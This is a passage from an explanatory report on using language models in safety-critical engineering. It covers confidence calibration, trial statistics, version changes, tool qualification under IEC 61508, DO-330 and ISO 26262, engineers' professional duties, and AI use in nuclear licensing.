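In the middle row, the model's stated confidence is higher than its accuracy. Ranking the answers by confidence is still useful, because the 40 answers below 95% contain 14 of the 17 errors.

Real models separate their right and wrong answers less well. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 audits of hospital records, with questions such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random from the same system, the right one had the higher stated confidence between 56% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A system's accuracy didn't predict how well its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

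The difference affects how much work people have to do. If the system accepts a share s of the answers, a proportion a of those are right, and reviewers get a proportion h of the rest right, overall reliability is

R = s × a + (1 − s) × h

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%, chose each system's confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if they could be 95% confident that at least 76% of the final answers were right. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. GPT-5.4 qualified with people reviewing 39.2% of its cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 with only 29.6%. By the formula, about 84% of the answers accepted from Claude Sonnet 5 without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

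The size of the gap is less certain than it looks. Each system used only certain confidence values, so the available thresholds sometimes required more review than was needed to meet the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. The 90% figure for reviewers was also an assumption, and it limits the whole system to 90%. Once the target reached 85%, people had to review over 90% of the cases for every system. An engineering office would want much more than 85% for a strength calculation, so on this evidence stated confidence would be of little use there.

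The wording of an answer is an even weaker signal. When models answered incorrectly in Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. An engineer who switches provider and sees fewer caveats may not have found a more accurate model. A professional appearance doesn't help either, as Topcu and colleagues found with the invented requirements for their military robot.

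### How much a clean record proves

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, where e is the constant 2.718, not the error probability. The chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The thresholds of 29 and 299 clean runs for the jet engine agent come from the same calculation.

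| Clean independent trials | Failure rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

At 20 minutes each, three million trials run one after another would take 114 years, and they would require three million jobs with known answers. A single failure also weakens the claim, since one failure in 300 trials supports a failure rate below about 1.6%, rather than the 1% supported by 300 trials without a failure.

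The trials have to be different jobs. Ten runs on each of 30 old brackets make 300 runs, but if the model reads each brief the same way every time, they are closer to 30 trials and support only 10%. Chatrath and colleagues keep repeated runs of a case together for this reason. They also require new cases whenever somebody changes the system after seeing its test results, because the old cases have helped shape it.

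Combining separate safeguards can support a lower failure rate than testing the model alone can. If the model's calculation, a hand calculation and a load test on the metal bracket each let a dangerous error through one time in a hundred, and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together once in a million. Three hundred trials of each safeguard without a failure could support its one-in-a-hundred figure. No practical number of trials could confirm that the failures are unrelated, so the engineer has to argue for it by looking for shared causes. For example, if the brief leaves out the technicians who stand on the bracket, both calculations and the load test will use too small a load.

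A clean record also isn't tool qualification, the formal evidence that some safety standards require before engineers rely on a program's output unchecked.

### When the model changes

Trial results apply to the system that produced them. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- If only the target or the cost of review changes, the team can recalculate from its existing records.
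- If the definition of a correct result changes, the team can rescore the old runs, provided the records contain everything the new definition needs.
- If the model, its tools, the surrounding software or the type of job changes materially, the team has to run the trials again.

A new model version belongs in the last group even when its name barely changes. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right for 49.7% of the question families, and Claude Fable 5.2 for 73.7%. A version that is better on average can still be worse at one kind of task. Comparisons between versions are also noisy. Yang and Wang found two cases in which a newer version rejected more impossible problems than an older one, but only one of the differences held up when they repeated the test.

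A model's settings matter as much as its version. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. An office that lowers this setting to save money can no longer assume its old error rate holds. The model can also change without any action by the office. During that study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

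The team should record the exact model, settings, tools and prompts with every trial, and keep a set of solved jobs to rerun after any change. Until the new results are in, it should check as much of the model's work as it would with an untested model. Rerunning thirty jobs would probably expose a serious decline, but even if all thirty succeed, they support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10%. If the team had been relying on a rate below 1%, it needs about 300 clean reruns to support that again.

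## What do safety standards and professional duties require?

To sell a brake designed with a language model's help, a company needs the evidence that safety standards specify, including evidence about the software its engineers used. An engineer's own estimate of the model's reliability isn't enough. Professional rules also make a named engineer answerable for the design. Most of these standards and rules are older than language models but still apply to them.

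### A model in the design office or in the product

When a language model helps engineers design a car's brakes, its errors matter only if they get into the design, and people have until the car's release to find them. A different AI system inside the car that decides when to brake acts while somebody is driving, so nobody can check each decision first.

Separate standards cover AI inside products. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* covers data quality, the control of failures and the evidence needed to argue that a vehicle using AI is safe. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, is getting a new edition. A draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into classes and sets extra requirements for one of them. BSI's draft of the software part separately sets out requirements for design and development tools.

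The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. As adopted in 2024, it requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which means people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need outside assessment, or if its use is on a list that includes operating critical infrastructure, hiring and policing. An AI system that controls a lift's emergency brake could be high-risk. A model that helped an engineer size the brake normally isn't, because it isn't a component of the lift and engineering design isn't on the list. But the list does include AI that evaluates workers' performance, so software that uses AI to grade engineers' reviews might be covered. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves most of its requirements to separate legislation.

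### How standards classify tools

Tool qualification is the formal evidence that lets engineers rely on a program's output without checking it. The usual example is a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for a chip. If a compiler inserts a fault, every car with that chip may have it.

The current edition of IEC 61508 has three classes of tool, which EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, summarises with examples.

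| Class | Effect on the safety system's software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Contributes nothing to the running code | Text editor |
| T2 | Can miss a fault but can't create one | Program that searches code for faults |
| T3 | Can put a fault into the code | Compiler |

A company must have evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation. A T1 tool needs no qualification and no analysis of what its errors could do. EL-Sayed considers this a gap, because T1 also includes software for managing requirements, where an error could affect safety. Language models widen the gap, because a model that drafts requirements but no code could fall into T1, even though models invented operating temperatures and costs for the military robot described earlier.

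The next edition of IEC 61508 may close this gap. In the version EL-Sayed presents, the evidence required depends on what kind of error the tool can make, how much safety depends on the tool and where the error would show up. For a tool that generates part of a system with the highest safety impact, the required level of confidence is 1 if errors are detectable in the tool's own input or output, 3 if they are detectable only in data derived from that output, and 4 if neither check is in place. Tools are exempt only if their errors matter very little compared with human errors, which would be hard to argue for a model that invents requirements. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft for voting, covers the subject in a separate mandatory annex. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected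 date for the finished edition.

Aviation uses a standard called DO-330 to qualify software tools. The US regulator, the FAA, recognises it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is the matching European document. Aircraft software has a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect would be minor. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the software level and on how engineers use the tool, with TQL-1 the most demanding. LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, lists all the combinations in its *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*.

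| How engineers use the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and its result replaces other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error, but replaces no other work | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A model that writes code for a level A flight control needs TQL-1 qualification if the company relies on that code without verifying it. Rapita Systems, another vendor, explains that a tool needs qualification when engineers use it to meet one of the standard's objectives and don't verify its output. The middle row covers using a model's review as a reason to skip some other check, which will be a common temptation with language models.

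All of these schemes concern software and electronics, so none of them applies directly to the pump bracket or to a plain steel brake disc. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* limits the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, to safety-related systems that include electrical or electronic parts, so the standard covers an electric brake.

### An electric brake under ISO 26262

An electric brake uses a motor to press the pads against the disc. In an invented example, an aluminium part behind the pads bends slightly under the force, a sensor measures the bending, and a controller converts the measurement into a force in kilonewtons. A language model writes the input for the finite element analysis that predicts how far the part bends, and engineers put the predicted figure into the controller.

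The part is aluminium and bends 15 micrometres per kilonewton. But the model's script gives it the stiffness of steel, which is about three times as high, so the analysis predicts 5 micrometres per kilonewton. When the brake presses with 10 kN, the part bends 150 micrometres and the controller calculates the force as 150/5, or 30 kN. A driver who needs 30 kN therefore gets 10 kN. The analysis still runs normally, and the plot of the bent part has the right shape.

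*Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, describes how to evaluate a tool under ISO 26262. The team lists each tool and each use of it, then asks whether a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product or cause somebody to miss one. If neither could happen, the tool impact is TI1 and the tool needs no qualification. A language model used in design work could clearly introduce such a fault, so its impact is TI2.

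Next the team lists what could go wrong. Wildmoser and colleagues suggest going through each part of the output with words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong". For the brake, this gives errors such as too many supports, too few loads or the wrong material. "Faulty script" is too vague to match with a check, but listing 20 ways the material could be wrong is unnecessary because they all lead to the same check.

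For each possible failure, the team then rates its confidence that something would prevent or detect it as high (TD1), medium (TD2) or low (TD3). When the impact is TI2, these ratings give tool confidence levels TCL1, TCL2 and TCL3 respectively. Despite the name, a higher TCL means the tool needs more evidence. A team might rate the wrong stiffness like this.

| What happens after the model writes the input | Detection | Result | Qualification |
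|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted figure goes straight into the controller | TD3 | TCL3 | Required |
| An engineer reads the script and looks at the plot | TD2 | TCL2 | Required |
| An engineer recalculates the bending from the drawing, and technicians press the finished part with a known force | TD1 | TCL1 | None |

The model and its error rate are the same in every row, and only the chance of catching the error changes. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, has a similar example, in which a code generator is at TCL3 if nobody checks the code and at TCL1 if engineers verify all of it. ZVEI also warns that a later change to the process can invalidate the rating. If the company drops the press test and relies on the engineer's look at the plot, the same model needs qualification.

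The rating is a judgement, and ISO 26262 leaves much of the procedure to the company. A team under pressure has an obvious reason to rate a quick look at a plot as TD1 (high confidence that errors will be caught). The team could test that rating by deliberately putting the steel stiffness into a few scripts and seeing whether the check catches it.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Engineers can qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3 through a record of successful use, evidence about how its developer built it, development to a safety standard, or validation, which here means testing the tool against its requirements. The methods required also depend on how dangerous a failure of the car's system would be. A commercial language model is difficult to qualify by any of these four methods.

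Validation depends on knowing what the tool should do. Engineers can check a compiler against the written definition of the language it translates, but nobody can write down the correct response to every design brief. A model can also answer the same request differently on different days, so passing a test gives only statistical evidence of how it will respond later. An office that buys access to a model usually can't inspect how the provider trained it, and providers train general models for much more than engineering.

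A record of use takes time to build. For safety software at the lowest of four integrity levels, EL-Sayed uses the 3/n rule to calculate that 95% confidence in less than one failure per million hours requires three million hours without a failure. Ordinary tools don't have to reach that figure, but a model may change before engineers can build even a modest record of its use.

IEC 61508 requires each new version of a support tool to be qualified. When a qualified tool or its operating environment changes, FAA guidance requires a change impact analysis to determine what must be verified again. A compiler's developer can list the functions that changed, but a new language model may behave differently on any task. A provider can also redirect an office's requests to a new model, as Google did during Kelly and colleagues' tests.

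Buying a "certified" model wouldn't solve this. In *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel*, Bagnara points out that a tool can be qualified only for a specific use in a specific setting, and calls boasts about certified tools a marketing hoax. A vendor can supply test suites and documents, but the user is responsible for choosing and qualifying the tool.

A company can download an open-weight model and keep the version and settings fixed. This prevents unannounced changes but doesn't define correct output. It is often simpler to have the model write a program once, verify the program, and then keep it fixed. The brake team could do this with the script that builds the analysis, which would then treat every new version of the part the same way. Verification is still essential. FAS's *FTP1009*, an informational paper on DO-330, explains that software used to build a tool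 at TQL-1 to TQL-4 also needs qualification if nobody verifies its output.

Some companies are trying to fit tools with variable output into these schemes. ELISA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026) presents an AI reviewer for the software requirements of DriveOS, an operating system for cars. The reviewer is classified as a tool under ISO 26262. Its inputs and review process are fixed, but its comments can vary. A reviewer is an easier case than a designer because it can miss a fault but doesn't write the requirements. The longer-term aim is for AI to generate material too, with other AI systems reviewing it and a person in charge.

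*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* proposes a chain of AI tools for every software development stage in ISO 26262, with very little human intervention. The paper acknowledges that the idea is mainly theoretical and that nobody has practical experience of it.

### The engineer who signs

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer seals certain plans and takes responsibility for them. In Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered how this responsibility applies when engineers use AI.

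The case concerns an environmental engineer whose mentor had retired. A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at a site, and the engineer used AI for both. For the report, the engineer checked the key facts against journal articles. For the plans, the engineer used an unfamiliar drafting tool, gave the result a cursory review and adjusted a few elements to suit the site. The client found misaligned dimensions, and the plans lacked safety features that local regulations required.

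NSPE's ethics board judged an engineer's use of AI to write a report partly ethical. The engineer had checked the report properly, but had put the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and left out technical citations. The board didn't object to the engineer also using AI for plans, but found that sealing them without having kept "responsible charge" was a violation.

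Responsible charge means taking an active part from conception to completion and personally making the engineering decisions, or directing the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings isn't enough. The board compares AI to an intern, with the engineer setting the constraints, challenging the proposals and understanding the result before accepting it.

The duty of responsible charge is stricter in one respect than the rules for tools. Under ISO 26262, the model may not need to be qualified if its output is checked thoroughly. But an engineer who verifies every number in an agent's complete design and seals it may still not have had responsible charge, because the agent made the decisions. The four checkpoints for the bracket come closer to meeting the duty, because the engineer settles the brief and chooses the concept before detailed work starts.

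NSPE's opinion is ethical guidance, while state boards enforce the licensing laws. In a 2024 advisory, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treated AI software as a tool and noted that its rules don't directly ban it. Many American engineers who design manufactured products don't need a licence, because most states exempt them, so a board may have no licensed engineer to discipline over a bad design. Their companies can still be liable for a defective product.

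ZVEI's guidance, from outside the United States, also leaves users responsible for using a tool suitably, though the vendor can help by supplying analyses and test cases. It advises companies about software, so it doesn't go as far as the personal duty NSPE gives engineers to take part in the design.

It is less clear whether an engineer must tell the client about the AI. The board's discussion suggests that AI had shaped the work enough to warrant disclosure under the rule on giving credit. But the board concludes that engineers have no duty to disclose AI use unless the contract requires it, though they should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

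A small number of reported accidents would be weak evidence that models are safe, because investigators may be unable to trace an error to a model. Case 24-2 isn't a documented accident, since it is an ethics case with no names and the client caught the errors. If a real bracket failed, an investigator might find 10 newtons where the calculation needed 98, but couldn't trace the number to a model without a record of who or what entered it. A design office can help investigators by saving the model's version, the request, the output and the name of the engineer who accepted it.

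### Nuclear applicants and their regulator both use models

In nuclear power, AI can speed up both the writing and the review of safety documents. In a demonstration for the US Department of Energy, a tool from the company Everstar turned preliminary safety documents into one chapter of a reactor licence application. The tool produced the 208-page chapter in about a day, while a team would typically need four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert who read the chapter compared it to a "Revision 0 document", a first draft that people would still revise.

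There is a large incentive to use AI to speed up licensing reviews at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) contrasts an application from around 2020 that took seven years and cost $500 million with a goal of 18 months and $10 million. An analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications found that 95% of the exchanges between applicants and the NRC involved no issue that blocked approval. The exchanges are therefore a reasonable target for automation, but most of the safety value of the process may come from the other 5%.

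NRC reviewers also use a generative AI tool, with selected documents and preset prompts, to assess requests to raise a reactor's power, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, a presentation by Nakanishi, a branch chief at the agency. Nakanishi describes the tool as "supporting, not replacing, professional judgment". An NRC official told Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, that the technology was already shortening reviews. The board that oversees safety at US defence nuclear sites also set terms for its own use of generative AI in December 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB enters brave new world of generative AI for safety* (2026).

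Rules on how applicants should check their models are less developed. The NRC says an assessment of AI provides a foundation for possible updates to its guidance and inspections.

### Does it matter who wrote the draft?

Some engineers think that approximate models don't belong in high-risk work at all. Galois' *Can we digitally engineer expertise for the masses?*, an essay from the early months of ChatGPT, argues that "close enough" is acceptable in everyday programming, but that in safety-critical engineering one error leads to others. It also argues that human review defeats the purpose, because if an expert has to interpret and filter everything a model produces, the company has only moved the bottleneck and still depends on that expert.

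The essay's doubts about what models can do are out of date, because an agent has since prepared jet engine loads correctly ten times in a row. Review is still the bottleneck, though. Reading a 208-page chapter at ten minutes a page takes about 35 hours, however quickly a model wrote it, and already overloaded reviewers may skim it instead.

The opposing view is that independent verification makes the source of a draft unimportant. People make mistakes too, and a wrong stiffness value has the same effect on a brake whether an engineer or a model produced it. If a company's checks are good enough to release an engineer's design, they should be good enough for a model's. ISO 26262 partly supports this view, since it doesn't require a tool to be qualified when the checks are good enough. NSPE's board requires at least as much scrutiny for AI-generated work as for human work.

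The hardest test for both views is an error that the design and its check share. Here are three possible errors in the electric brake.

| Error | A second model reviews the script | An engineer recalculates from the brief | Technicians test the real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel's stiffness used for aluminium | May catch it | Should catch it | Should catch it |
| Ambiguous brief misread by the model | May misread it the same way | May catch it | Catch it if the test reflects the real use |
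| Brief doesn't mention that brakes get hot | Likely to miss it | Misses it without knowledge of brakes | Catch it only if they heat the part |

The heat problem is a reason not to ban models. At 200 °C, aluminium is roughly a tenth less stiff, so the part bends more and the controller overestimates the force. An engineer working only from the same brief would make the same mistake without AI.

The misread brief suggests that the source does matter. An independent check that catches 90% of errors misses 5 of 50 wrong scripts. If 15 of the 50 are wrong because of a misreading that the checker shares, the check misses all 15, along with three or four of the other 35. That makes about 18, almost four times as many, even though the check is just as good at finding other errors.

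The source of a draft therefore determines which checks are independent of it. ZVEI's guideline accepts two different code generators as a check on each other, because they are unlikely to fail in the same way. This is reasonable for conventional programs that different teams wrote from a precise definition. It is much less safe for language models, since most of those Kelly and colleagues tested failed on the same spatial question. The nuclear industry faces a similar risk if an applicant's model and a regulator's model miss the same assumption.

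The case for verification is stronger than the case for a ban, but only where an independent check exists and somebody has time to do it. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) take a position between the two. They classify uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its errors and how easily people can inspect the output, and they warn against both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection.

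Galois is still right about some tasks. Suppose a model predicts how a part will behave after 20 years in service, and there is no hand calculation, relevant test or comparable part to check the prediction against. The detection rating is then TD3, and ISO 26262 would require the model to be qualified at TCL3. There is no practical way to qualify a general language model yet, so the engineer should use a method that can be qualified or change the design so that a test is possible.

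For everything else, the team can write down before work starts who or what produces the draft, what information the checker starts from, and which mistake could affect both the draft and the check. For the brake, the checker would start from the part's drawing and the measured temperature of a brake in use, without seeing the model's script. The technicians would heat the part before pressing it.
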